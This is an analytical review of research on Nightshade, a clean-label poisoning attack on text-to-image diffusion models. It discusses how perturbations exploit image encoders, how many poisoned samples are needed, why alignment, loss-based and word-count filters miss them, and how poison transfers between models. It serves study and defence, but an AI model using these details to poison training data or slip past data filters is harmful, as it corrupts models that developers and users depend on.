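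The attacker reaches this maximum by raising every pixel value with a positive derivative and lowering every one with a negative derivative, so that thousands of tiny contributions add up. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. But the attacker wants to control the whole latent, which has 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a single set of pixel changes. The best change for one number will be wrong for others, so the attacker has to compromise.

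In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured how much AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, three tools designed to stop people from imitating or editing pictures, change a picture's pixels and its latent. PhotoGuard moves the latent towards that of a target image, much as Nightshade does, and Mist does so as part of a broader objective. When pixels and latents were put on a common scale, the largest change to any latent number could be ten times as large as the largest change to any pixel value. They found this pattern in anime, artworks, landscapes and portraits.

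A ratio of maximum changes doesn't measure how much of the distance to the target a latent has covered. Decoding the latent gives a better idea, because if the latent of an altered dog photo matched that of a cat photo, the decoder would produce the cat. Xue and colleagues passed altered pictures through the encoder and then the decoder, with no denoising in between. The pictures came out blurred, covered in coloured patterns or, with PhotoGuard and Mist, marked with the pattern of the target image. Editing the pictures with the full model produced the same defects.

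The altered photo looks like a dog, but its latent no longer represents the photo accurately, and decoding the latent reveals the mismatch. This doesn't hinder the attack in ordinary training, because the training program never decodes the latents. A developer who decoded some of them might notice that something was wrong.

Xue and colleagues also bypassed the encoder and perturbed the latents directly, to see whether the denoiser had a similar weakness. Its noise predictions remained reasonable, even though they allowed changes nearly ten times as large as those they had allowed for pixels. This supports the view that Nightshade exploits a weakness in the encoder. The denoiser learns the wrong association because the latent it receives is seriously wrong, and small errors would not be enough.

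None of these tests used Nightshade itself, and its latents appear to stop well short of the anchor's. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that combine text and images, applied Nightshade to 500 dog photos from a public dataset and compared their features in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A check on feature similarity detected every Nightshade sample, but only 22% of samples with plainly wrong captions. If Nightshade had turned dog latents into ordinary cat latents, the two detection rates should have been similar. *SoK* suggests that the perturbations move images only as far as the boundary between dogs and cats. This is a guess from detection results, and the survey did not retrain a model on the samples.

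Martin and colleagues found that pictures altered by Glaze and Nightshade still group by what they show, and they describe the change as "structured feature-level deformation rather than semantic dislocation". They also found that the added detail follows the strongest patterns in each picture, unlike evenly spread noise. But they took their features from LightShed's detector, a network built to find perturbations. An altered dog photo can group with other dog photos in that network's features but not in the VAE's. Their results therefore describe the perturbation as a signal but don't establish what a generator learns from it.

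### Results for one poisoned concept

The samples may be enough in combination even if each latent moves only part of the way. In tests by Shan and colleagues, 50 Nightshade samples gave success rates of 70–80%, and 200 gave rates above 84%. The dirty-label attack had needed about 750 samples to do as well on the finished models. The images that CLIP still classified as correct were often badly formed. Shan and colleagues summarise these results as complete control over a prompt in SDXL with fewer than 100 samples, a stronger claim than a 70–80% success rate at 50 samples would suggest.

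DeepFloyd was again one of the four models. The explanation above does not quite fit it, because DeepFloyd works on pixels and has no VAE, so the attacker has to take features from some other network. When the attacker's encoder differs from the victim's, the results vary a good deal between models.

The attack also worked on longer prompts. Shan and colleagues asked the poisoned models for dogs in the Amazon rainforest, dogs from behind, blue dogs and dogs in the style of Van Gogh. The success rate stayed at about 90% in each case. Rewording a prompt therefore doesn't avoid the poison, at least as long as the prompt still contains the poisoned word.

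Using a related word doesn't help much either. A text encoder gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings, so training that changes the denoiser's response to "dog" also changes its response to "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". Shan and colleagues call this bleed-through. They measured it by poisoning one concept and testing 1,999 others, which they grouped by distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's feature space. The table gives the average share of pictures that CLIP did not recognise as the concept in the prompt.

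| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | 100 poison samples | 200 poison samples | 300 poison samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The last row is within the error rate of a clean model, so most of the vocabulary was unaffected. The damage is serious for about 18 close neighbours, and with 300 samples it also affects a further 52 concepts about half the time. It can spread to associated concepts as well as synonyms. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures of dragons and pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy illustrator, but did not affect pictures of chairs.

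More clean data makes the attack harder. Shan and colleagues tested this on the model they trained from scratch by adding clean pictures related to the poisoned concept and measuring how much poison was needed for a success rate above 90%. The amount rose in proportion to the clean data and averaged about 2% of it. This figure is rough. For the average concept, with 2,260 related pictures, it would mean only about 45 samples, while in the main tests 50 samples didn't quite reach 80%. It is still far below the figure for the dirty-label attack, where 1,000 mislabelled pictures are 44% of 2,260.

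The Nightshade paper also continued training a poisoned SDXL on clean images only. The attack's success rate fell slowly and was still 84% after another 200,000 images.

### Matching a hundred dogs with a hundred

Suppose a developer continues training a finished model on 100,000 new pictures, and 0.1% of them, or about 100, show dogs. If an attacker gets 100 poison samples for "dog" into the update, they make up only about 0.1% of all its pictures but about half of those with "dog" in the caption.

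The update doesn't include the hundreds of thousands of dog pictures from the original training, so they can't offset the poisoned images. Their influence survives only in the model's weights, which the update is changing. A developer could make the attack harder by mixing some of the old pictures back in.

The same arithmetic makes it less surprising that the damage outlasted the extra training. If 0.1% of pictures show dogs, a further 200,000 clean pictures contain only about 200 dogs, so very little of that training concerns the damaged word. Training on a few thousand clean pictures of the poisoned concept, which someone who knew the concept could collect, would be a much more demanding test of persistence.

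If a model is trained from scratch on 600 million pictures and 0.1% of them (600,000) show dogs, an attacker would need 12,000 poison samples, equal to 2% of the number of dog pictures. This assumes that the 2% ratio holds for a training run hundreds of times larger than the one in which Shan and colleagues measured it. Fewer would be needed for a rarer concept, but pictures of related concepts also count towards the total. With those included, most concepts make up no more than 0.2% of the dataset, so the number could be as high as 24,000.

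An attacker would have trouble placing even 12,000 dog photos where a developer will collect them. Carlini and colleagues thought a buyer of expired domains could control 40,000 pictures, but the captions of those pictures are fixed. If 0.1% of the captions mention dogs, the attacker can use only 40 of the pictures.

Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a tool for artists and other owners of pictures to deter companies from training on their work without permission. The poisoned samples would come from many people posting pictures they would have posted anyway, but their efforts would combine only if they poisoned the same concepts.

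### Tests by other researchers

No outside group appears to have repeated Nightshade's main experiment, which covered 121 concepts, counted the poison samples and measured success rates. Ding and colleagues' later study of implosion extends Nightshade considerably, but it comes from the same Chicago laboratory, and Shan is a co-author.

The closest thing to an independent replication comes from Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in an appendix to *Silent Branding Attack*. They tried Nightshade while testing whether existing attacks could make a model add a company's logo to its images. They perturbed a variety of dog photos towards a single picture of a cat. The attack worked in that the model stopped drawing dogs, but it drew that one cat whatever else the prompt contained. For "A photo of a dog playing in the pool", it returned the same cat with no pool.

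When Jang and colleagues used varied cat pictures as targets instead, the effect faded or the quality of the generated pictures dropped sharply. They attributed this to the original dog photos, which influenced training more than the targets did.

The training loss suggests why variety might matter so much. At the noisiest steps, almost nothing of the latent is left, and the guess that minimises the squared error is close to the average of all latents that go with the caption. Suppose each perturbation moves a dog's latent a fraction $s$ of the way to its target. The average poisoned latent is then

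$$(1-s)\,\bar z_{\text{dog}} + s\,\bar z_{\text{target}},$$

where the bars stand for averages over the samples. With a single target, the second term is one complete cat, faint but always the same. With many targets it is an average of different cats in different positions, in which most of the detail cancels. A dirty-label attack has less of a problem with this, because its latents are all those of real cats and $s$ is 1.

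If this is right, Nightshade depends heavily on how similar its anchor images are. Shan and colleagues use a set of generated cats, which should be more varied than one fixed picture but less varied than a random selection. Their success rates don't settle the question, because CLIP scoring gives full credit both to a model that returns the same cat for every dog prompt and to one that draws a new cat each time and puts it in a pool when the prompt mentions one. The difference hardly matters to an artist who wants to make a stolen dataset useless, but it matters more to an attacker who wants the substitution to look natural.

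Jang and colleagues illustrate their replication with only a handful of pictures and give no success rates. Their main aim was to show why their own attack on logos needed another method. Still, the replication confirms, independently of the University of Chicago team, that perturbed dog photos can make a model generate a cat.

Most other independent tests concern whether a model can copy an artist's style. Januseva and Zarina trained eight small models on illustrations that one of them had drawn, using unprotected pictures for one model and pictures altered with Glaze, Nightshade or Mist for the other seven. They then asked 71 people, including artists, to judge the results. Such a test can help an illustrator decide whether to use the software, but it can miss Nightshade's intended effect, which is to replace one concept with another.

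Their models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, and can work with as few as 20 pictures. Some hobbyists who also use LoRA say that Nightshade does nothing. *Glaze and the Effectiveness of Anti-AI Methods for Diffusion Models* (2024), a pseudonymous post on the Hugging Face website, reports that Nightshade's pictures don't harm a LoRA. It gives no data, and it describes Nightshade as an attack on the program that writes captions, which doesn't match the published objective. The post also mentions a reply from the Glaze team, who say that tests with LoRA fail because it isn't full fine-tuning, and dismisses this as a fabrication. Training on known numbers of clean and poisoned pictures of the same concept, once with LoRA and once with all the denoiser's weights free to change, would settle the disagreement.

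## Why accurate captions make poison hard to filter

The text that websites attach to pictures often has little to do with what the pictures show, so the makers of large training collections score each image against its caption and discard the pairs that match badly. They would do this even without the threat of poisoning. Such an alignment filter should remove a photo of a cat captioned "a photo of a dog". It is much less likely to remove a slightly altered photo of a dog with the same caption.

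*LAION-5B* (2022) describes a typical filter, which uses CLIP. One encoder turns the image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, another turns the caption $y$ into a vector $g(y)$, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}.$$

LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26, which removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates. Other collections used different cutoffs. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), LAION-400M required a score of 0.3, while DataComp kept the top 30% of its pairs.

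### Three hundred poison samples

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested an alignment filter on both kinds of poison, using 300 samples for each poisoned concept. They set the filter to flag 10% of clean pairs (its false positive rate). On mislabelled samples, it had 91% precision (the share of flagged pairs that were poison) and 89% recall (the share of the poison that it flagged). On Nightshade samples, precision was 63% and recall 47%. The table turns these percentages into counts and adds a second filter, based on training loss, with the same false positive rate.

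| | Mislabelled samples, alignment filter | Nightshade samples, alignment filter | Nightshade samples, high-loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 91% | 63% | 73% |
| Recall | 89% | 47% | 47% |
| Poison samples removed | 267 | 141 | 141 |
| Poison samples left | 33 | 159 | 159 |
| Clean pairs removed | 26 | 83 | 52 |

The last row is calculated from the precision. If 141 poison samples are 63% of the flagged pairs, the filter flagged 224 pairs, of which 83 were clean.

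Recall is the better figure for comparing the two attacks, because the two precision figures seem to come from different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. If 83 clean pairs are 10% of the clean pairs in the Nightshade test, there were about 830 of them, compared with about 260 in the test on mislabelled samples. Neither mixture resembles a real training set. Among a million clean pairs and 300 Nightshade samples, the same filter would flag 100,000 clean pairs and 141 poisoned ones. Only one flagged pair in about 710 would be poison, too few to pick out by hand. The developer would have to discard all the flagged pairs, although someone who already discards 90% of a web crawl might accept losing another 10%.

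Discarding the samples that the alignment filter flags hardly weakens Nightshade. When Shan and colleagues trained on the remaining samples, the attack's success rate, as judged by CLIP, fell by less than 4%. Their tests with fewer samples suggest why, since 200 worked almost as well as 300. An attacker who starts with 300 samples and loses 141 still has more than enough. An attacker who expects the filter can also post twice as many pictures.

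The filter hinders a dirty-label attack much more than it hinders Nightshade. For 750 samples to get past the filter, about as many as the dirty-label attack needed on SDXL, the attacker would have to plant about 6,800. A Nightshade attacker who wants 100 to get through would have to plant about 190. The filter therefore raises the number of samples the dirty-label attack needs from 7.5 times Nightshade's to 36 times, assuming that the samples the filter misses are as potent as the rest.

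Mislabelled samples can be even easier to find. Wu and colleagues altered photos so that a captioning program described them wrongly, then tested an alignment filter on the mislabelled pairs. The filter removed every one of these pairs at a false positive rate of 5%. The captions for the clean photos also came from a captioning program. They probably matched the photos better than web text would have, which would make the wrong captions stand out.

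### What each encoder keeps

Shan and colleagues think the filter misses so much of Nightshade's poison because its image encoder was trained for a different task from the generator's. The filter uses CLIP's image encoder, which was trained to match images with captions. For that task, it helps to keep details that captions tend to mention, such as the presence of a dog, but the exact texture of the dog's fur matters little. The generator's encoder needs to keep that texture too, because it is trained to produce latents from which the decoder can rebuild the picture.

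Nightshade uses the gradients of the generator's encoder to choose its pixel changes. To a first approximation, these changes alter the CLIP score by

$$s(x+\delta, y) - s(x,y) \approx \nabla_x s(x,y)\cdot\delta .$$

This product is large only if the perturbation $\delta$ lines up with the direction in which CLIP's score changes fastest. Nightshade's objective doesn't require this alignment, so the latent can move towards a cat while CLIP's features still match the word "dog".

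Nightshade's LPIPS limit on perturbations probably also makes its poison harder to filter. LPIPS compares images using features from a network trained to recognise objects, so a low limit keeps the altered photo close to the original in those features as well as to the human eye.

But the two encoders can't be completely independent. A filter that flags 10% of clean pairs flagged 47% of Nightshade's samples. If the perturbation had no effect on CLIP's features, the filter should have flagged about 10% of them, or even fewer because Nightshade selects captions that are almost entirely about the concept. Something in the altered pictures evidently lowers the score, so the explanation based on the encoders' different training tasks is only partly right.

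Some clean-label attacks on other models leave no such trace. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on 19 attacks against CLIP and vision-language models, which take images and text and write text. A filter based on CLIP scores, with a false positive rate of about 5%, removed 94–100% of the poison from several attacks but none from Shadowcast and MP-Nav, two attacks on vision-language models. Discarding pairs at random at the same rate would have removed about 5% of the poison, so the images and text in these poisoned pairs must have matched unusually well. A filter that uses a vision-language model to check whether the image and text agree did little better, removing 14% of Shadowcast's poison and none of MP-Nav's while discarding 23% of the clean data.

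Their own method removed all the poison from both attacks, along with 7% and 4% of the clean data. It looks at how each pair relates to the rest of the dataset instead of judging it alone. One of its measurements starts from a pair and moves to pairs with similar images, then from those to pairs with similar texts. It repeats this in the opposite order and compares where the two routes lead:

$$D_i = \lVert (P_xP_y - P_yP_x)_{i,:} \rVert_2 ,$$

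where $P_x$ and $P_y$ contain the weights for moving between similar images and between similar texts. For an ordinary dog photo with an ordinary caption, both routes should mostly lead to other dogs. A large $D_i$ means that the image and the text place the pair in different company.

This method might not work on Nightshade because it uses CLIP's features, and an altered image of a dog may still have features close to those of other dog images. It may also miss small amounts of poison. When Li and colleagues tested it on one other attack, it failed to detect the poison at all four of the rates they tried below 5%, and 300 poisoned samples in a million is only 0.03%.

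### Loss, gradients and word counts

A high-loss filter runs each new image-caption pair through a generator trained on clean data and discards the pairs whose noise the generator predicts worst. The developer doesn't need a separate check that the caption fits the image. The generator works on the latent from its own encoder, and the latent of the altered dog image no longer quite resembles that of a dog. A caption that seems accurate to people therefore doesn't obviously protect a poisoned pair from this filter.

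Even so, the high-loss filter found only 47% of the Nightshade samples, and removing them lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5%. Many clean image-caption pairs from the web also have a high loss because their subjects are unusual or their captions are poor. Shan and colleagues warn that a model needs some of these pairs to learn to draw unusual things.

Wu and colleagues found that a high-loss filter removed 45% of their mislabelled samples at a false positive rate of 5%. The two experiments used different data and thresholds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that accurate captions help poison evade this kind of filter.

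A narrower dataset makes detection easier. The feature check in *SoK* caught every Nightshade sample but few mislabelled ones, but it used dog photos from a single public dataset, which vary much less than images from a web crawl. Still, the check reversed the alignment filter's ranking of the two attacks. Shan and colleagues accept that a developer might build an alignment filter with features closer to the generator's, but they didn't test one.

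They also looked for outliers among the samples' training gradients, but that didn't stop the attack either. This may be partly because Nightshade aligns the gradients of its samples, and a gradient with many close neighbours doesn't look like an outlier.

Another possible warning sign is a sudden increase in captions that mention one concept. To see how much these counts vary without an attack, Shan and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-Aesthetic. The counts differed by more than 30% for about 19% of concepts. When they added 300 poison samples to the training data for a model trained from scratch, the count changed by less than 30% for over 91% of the poisoned concepts. An alarm set at 30% would therefore miss most of the attacks and go off for about a fifth of ordinary concepts. Even when it caught an attack, it would show only which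 word to investigate, not which pictures to remove.

Word counts should work better on small updates. In the earlier example of an update with about 100 dog pictures, another 100 poison samples would double the count for "dog". A developer would notice this if the share of dog pictures was normally stable, though a popular film about a dog could also raise the count this much.

### Who writes the caption

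Wu and colleagues write that clean-label attacks "do not require the attacker to have control over the captions", provided the captions are clean. An attacker who does control a caption can still keep it accurate.

In Nightshade's main experiments, the attacker could change the text of poison samples as well as the images, and the method selected captions closely tied to the targeted concept. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* similarly advises artists to choose one word for the main subject and put it in the alternative text, in the caption or somewhere near the image, because this makes the poison more effective.

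A different test gives evidence that an attacker can do without control over the captions. Shan and colleagues replaced every caption in the poisoned dataset, including those of the clean pictures, with new ones written by a captioning model called BLIP. BLIP often mentioned the poisoned concept or a related one in its captions for altered pictures. After training on the new captions, the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%, both for the model trained from scratch and for SDXL.

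The same procedure should defeat an ordinary dirty-label attack. BLIP would describe the cat as a cat, and the poison sample would become a useful training example. This matters in practice because, as Wu and colleagues found, every model since DALL-E 3 whose developers disclose the source of its captions has used machine-written ones. An attacker could instead use a different attack, perturbing the picture so that the captioner writes a false caption.

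The BLIP test shows that Nightshade's poison can survive when BLIP replaces the original captions. But the test used 300 samples, many more than the attack needs, so the original captions could still matter. If BLIP had left the dog out of half its captions, about 150 useful samples would have remained, and the success rate might have fallen only a little. Repeating the test with 50 samples would better show how much the original captions contribute.

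The attacker also still chose the pictures. Nightshade starts with photos that match captions focused on dogs, so the dog is probably the main subject, and most captioners would mention it. The test did not include random photos that merely contain a dog, or the long, detailed captions that many newer captioners write. Such captions could spread the effect of a poison sample over more words. Wu and colleagues cite Nightshade as demonstrating immunity to captioners in general, but results from BLIP alone are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

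Captions that strangers wrote years ago are another untested case. A buyer of expired domains could look for captions that mention dogs and serve altered dog photos at the image URLs paired with them. The captions would be accurate, but the attacker would have chosen them without writing them. Many will be less suitable than Nightshade's, and there may be too few for the attacker to be selective.

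### Stealthy to whom

Clean-label poison is stealthier in three ways: it passes general-purpose alignment filters more often, it keeps its effect when a captioner rewrites the text, and its pictures fit their captions when a person inspects them. The Nightshade paper's experiments directly support only the first two. In its user study, people rated pictures that poisoned models had generated and were not asked to find altered pictures in the training data. The closest evidence on human inspection is still the study in which professional annotators missed most of the correctly labelled poison made for a classifier.

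How useful inspection is depends on which pictures people check. Suppose a million pictures include 300 poison samples and a developer checks 1,000 at random. The chance of seeing at least one poison sample is about one in four, whatever the captions say. But if users complain that the model can't draw dogs, the developer will look at the dog pictures. If there are 2,260 clean pictures related to dogs, which is the average for a concept in the model trained from scratch, about one in nine of the pictures would be poisoned. The developer would soon notice cat pictures captioned as dogs. Nightshade's poison samples look like dogs, so the developer could look through just as many of them without recognising the cause.

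The advantage also depends on how strongly the attacker alters the pictures. According to the University of Chicago's guide, a higher intensity setting makes the poison stronger but generally makes the changes more visible. The guide also advises artists not to label their pictures "Nightshaded", since a developer could then filter them out by searching for the word.

Purpose-built detectors such as LightShed can still detect these pictures and remove the perturbations, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. Shawn Shan, Nightshade's lead author, told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that mislabelled pictures are fairly easy to remove and that there may be ways to recognise altered ones too. Shan added that artists also win if companies filter out their pictures, because the companies then don't train on them.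 An attacker who wants to corrupt the model gains nothing from this.

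## What white-box access means and how far poison transfers

Wu and colleagues write that an attacker needs white-box access to a diffusion model, or at least knowledge of its feature space, to make clean-label poison for it. They also predict that poison computed for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models". They give no measurements for either claim.

The main published measurement, from the Nightshade paper, suggests otherwise. Shawn Shan and colleagues made poison with one model and used it against a different one, and the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time. Shan, Stanley Wu, Haitao Zheng and Ben Zhao co-wrote both papers.

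### A perturbation for three pixels

Nightshade finds its perturbations by following gradients through an image encoder. This requires access to the encoder's weights, but they don't have to be exactly the same as the victim model's.

Suppose an encoder multiplies three pixel values by the weights $w = (3, -1, 2)$ and adds the results to get a single number. The attacker wants to raise this number as far as possible and may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The gradient of the output is simply the list of weights, so the attacker should raise the first and third pixels and lower the second:

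$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) = (0.1, -0.1, 0.1), \qquad w\cdot\delta = 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6 .$$

If the victim uses a different encoder, with weights $(2, -1, 2)$, the same perturbation shifts its output by 0.5. This is the largest shift the budget allows, because each weight has the same sign as before, so the attacker loses nothing by using the wrong encoder.

With weights $(1, 2, 2)$, the same perturbation shifts the output by only 0.1, although a perturbation made for this encoder would shift it by 0.5. The second weight is now positive, so lowering the second pixel works against the attacker. For any victim weights $w'$, the shift is

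$$w'\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\Big(\sum_i |w'_i| \;-\; 2\sum_{i \in M} |w'_i|\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of pixels whose weights have opposite signs in the two encoders. Transfer is good if both encoders respond in the same direction to the pixels that matter most to the victim's. An attacker with no encoder at all would have to guess the signs, and random guesses produce a shift of zero on average.

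An attacker with several encoders can look for a compromise. Adding $(3, -1, 2)$ and $(1, 2, 2)$ gives $(4, 1, 4)$, so the combined perturbation raises all three pixels and shifts the two outputs by 0.4 and 0.5, instead of 0.6 and 0.1. The multi-surrogate attacks on classifiers used the same idea, whereas Nightshade works with one model at a time.

A real encoder isn't linear, so its gradient changes with the picture, and the program has to recompute it at every step. Shan and colleagues used 500 steps, which took an average of 94 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

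Even so, choosing the direction of each change matters as much as the example suggests. *VOID* (2026), a study of tools that protect pictures from imitation, compared Nightshade's perturbations with random noise, limiting both to changes of at most 8 out of 255 per pixel value. The study fine-tuned models on the altered pictures and measured the damage by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which rises as generated pictures depart from a reference set. The FID averaged 22 for random noise and 141 for Nightshade across five datasets and three fine-tuning methods, one of which was LoRA. The result therefore also casts some doubt on the claim that Nightshade has no effect on LoRA training. However, FID doesn't measure whether the models drew the destination concept.

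### What Nightshade takes from a model

Nightshade uses a text-to-image model in three steps, and only one of them requires looking inside a network.

| Step | Network the attacker uses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose captions closely tied to "dog" | Text encoder | Its outputs |
| Generate anchor images of cats | A complete image generator | Its finished pictures |
| Compute the perturbations | Image encoder | Its weights, to compute gradients |

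The generator that makes the anchor images contains a denoiser, but the attacker doesn't need to examine its weights. The attack also doesn't use the developer's training code or the clean part of the training data. Shan and colleagues assume the attacker can add image-caption pairs to the dataset and has a copy of some open model, such as Stable Diffusion, but has no access to the victim's training or deployment.

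An attacker also can't literally have "white-box access to the diffusion model itself", because they have to publish the pictures before the developer trains on them. At that point, the denoiser's final weights don't exist yet, so even an insider couldn't read them. At best, the attacker can have an earlier version of the model or a component that training will leave unchanged.

Shan and colleagues gave their attacker this advantage in their first tests. For Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, the attacker had the clean pretrained model that the developer was about to update, and for the model trained from scratch, the attacker had an unpoisoned version of it. The success rates for 50 or 100 samples come from these favourable conditions. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the main experiments fairly accurately but overstate what the attack requires.

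Nightshade requires the weights of an image encoder similar enough to the victim's. This is far less than full white-box access as Wei and colleagues define it, but more than an attacker could learn by looking at finished pictures. *The Alignment Illusion* correctly says that Nightshade needs no access to the training pipeline, but doesn't mention the encoder. Its own clean-label attack, which poisons the preference data used in a later stage of training, similarly assumes that the attacker can only submit data but has the weights of a public network such as CLIP.

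In the three-pixel example, an attacker without the weights could change one pixel at a time and watch the output. This would be slow for a photo with 786,432 pixel values, even with methods that estimate the gradient from fewer trials, because the gradient changes during the search and has to be estimated again. The attacker would also need to see the latents, but commercial services normally return only finished pictures. Some later attacks do not use gradients, though they have aims other than replacing dogs with cats.

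### Encoders that several models share

An attacker often doesn't need a substitute encoder, because many models use the same one. According to Ding and colleagues, all Stable Diffusion 1 models use the same VAE. Stable Diffusion 2 models keep its encoder and change only the decoder. SDXL's VAE has the same architecture, but its developers retrained it on higher-quality images.

A picture altered for Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore produces the same latent in Stable Diffusion 2.1, as long as both receive the same pixels. The same is true of models fine-tuned from these versions, unless their developers also changed the encoder. An attacker can get the exact encoder that all these models share from a single public download, so an attack on any of them is white-box with respect to the encoder, even if the developer has kept the fine-tuned denoiser secret.

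The condition that both models receive the same pixels can fail, because a developer may crop, compress or resize a picture, which alters the perturbation before it reaches the encoder. Nightshade crops pictures to 512 by 512 pixels before computing the perturbation, but SDXL works at 1,024 by 1,024. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) reuses pictures altered for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on SDXL after the training script enlarges them by interpolation, so the test changes both the encoder and the pixels. An attacker who knew the training resolution in advance could compute the perturbation at that resolution.

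An attacker faces a more serious problem when a company trains its own encoder and keeps it private, because the attack then has to transfer from a public encoder. The same applies to designs such as SpeeDiff, in which the encoder changes along with the denoiser. It is hard to know how many large developers use private encoders. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 image generators and found that, after 2023, every developer that disclosed its captioner, except OpenAI and Google, had used a public one. This suggests that developers are generally willing to reuse public components, but the survey didn't cover image encoders.

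Poison made for one encoder can also become outdated before anyone trains on it, unless it transfers to newer encoders. An artist may alter a picture for the encoders of 2024, and a developer may download it that year but train on it two years later with a new encoder. The artist can replace the picture on a website but can't update copies that developers have already downloaded.

### Two hundred samples against four models

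To measure transfer, Shan and colleagues made poison samples with each of their four models and used 200 from each set to attack every model. The table shows the share of generated pictures that CLIP did not classify as the poisoned concept.

| Model used to make the poison | Latent diffusion model trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
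| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The average rate was 91% when the attacker and the developer used the same model, and 83% when they used different ones. Clean models had rates under 8%, so Wu and colleagues' prediction that poison would have little impact on other models is wrong for these four models.

The drop of eight percentage points may understate the loss, because 200 samples are more than the attack needs under favourable conditions. When the attacker and the victim used the same model, 50 samples gave success rates of 70–80%. In the worst case in the table, 200 samples made with the from-scratch model succeeded 72% of the time against SDXL. Each of those samples may therefore have been only about a quarter as effective as one made with SDXL itself. A test with 50 samples would show the loss from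 transfer more clearly. An attacker can make up for such a loss by posting more pictures, but not if they can place only a few dozen.

The table also can't show how much of the loss comes from the encoder, because attackers who switched models also changed the source of the caption scores and anchor images. The from-scratch model was trained on only a million images and probably generates less convincing cats than SDXL, so its poison might be weaker even if its image encoder matched the target's perfectly. SDXL's poison lost the least in transfer. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the model's better performance and more general image features, but better anchor images could be part of the reason. Changing only the encoder, while keeping the captions and anchor images the same, would separate these effects.

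Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL are the most informative pair to compare, because their encoders have the same architecture but were trained separately. Poison made with Stable Diffusion 2 succeeded 78% of the time against SDXL, compared with 91% for SDXL's own poison. Poison made with SDXL succeeded 85% of the time against Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 87% for Stable Diffusion 2's own poison. Retraining an encoder on other pictures therefore does little to stop the attack. These results are weaker evidence about encoders with a different design.

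Nightshade's poison transfers badly to CLIP, whose encoder serves a different purpose, but two encoders trained to rebuild pictures are likely to respond to many of the same details. Both facts help the attacker, whose poison has to work on the developer's generator without affecting the developer's filter. If a developer built a generator on features like CLIP's, poison made with an ordinary VAE would probably have less effect, and poison made for that generator's encoder would be easier for a CLIP filter to catch.

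Wu and colleagues rely on the poor transfer to captioners to explain why clean-label poison keeps its accurate captions. The table shows that this poor transfer does not generalise to other diffusion models.

### Why the denoiser's weights matter so little

Tests of image-protection tools suggest that the denoiser is harder to fool than the encoder, so an attacker without the denoiser's weights may not be at a disadvantage.

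Some of these tools search for pixel changes that make the denoiser predict the noise badly. The gradient they follow is, up to a constant, an average of the product

$$(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\;\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}.$$

The first factor is the denoiser's error, the second is the gradient through the denoiser, and the third is the gradient through the image encoder to the pixels. Xue and colleagues left out the second factor, which doubled the speed of the calculation and halved its memory use without weakening the protection. Their method still had to run the denoiser to obtain its error. Nightshade doesn't need to run the denoiser at all, because its objective compares only the encoder's outputs.

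*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes a test closer to poisoning, since it involves training. The researchers took a method that alters photos to disrupt DreamBooth and applied it to the latents instead of the pixels. They fine-tuned a model on the altered latents. The attack, which no longer used gradients through the VAE's encoder, was much less effective.

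*CAT* (2025) compares nine protection methods, each limited to changing a pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. All nine moved the latents of face photos further than random noise with the same limit did. This is the expected result if the methods all work by exploiting the encoder, whatever their stated objectives.

A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a measure of uncertainty for each latent number, and the latent is a random draw based on both. *VOID* estimates that the uncertainty is about eight times as sensitive to pixel changes as the mean, and that the mean tends to shrink perturbations. Methods that steer a picture towards a target left its latent with an average similarity of about 0.65 to the original. These results seem to conflict with the tenfold amplification that Xue and colleagues measured, though the two studies used different scales. They fit the earlier evidence that Nightshade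 moves a latent only part of the way to its target. *VOID*'s own FID figures for Nightshade show that partial movement is still enough to do damage.

### Models that work directly on pixels

A pixel-space diffusion model has no image encoder for an attacker to exploit. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, tested whether such models have a similar weakness elsewhere. They gave the attacker full white-box access to each diffusion model, including its denoiser, and searched for pixel changes that would ruin the model's edits of a picture. The table gives the FID of the edited pictures when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. A large increase in FID means the attack worked.

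| Model | Works on | FID, original pictures | FID, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents | 44 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 226 |
| DiT | Latents | 131 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 188 |
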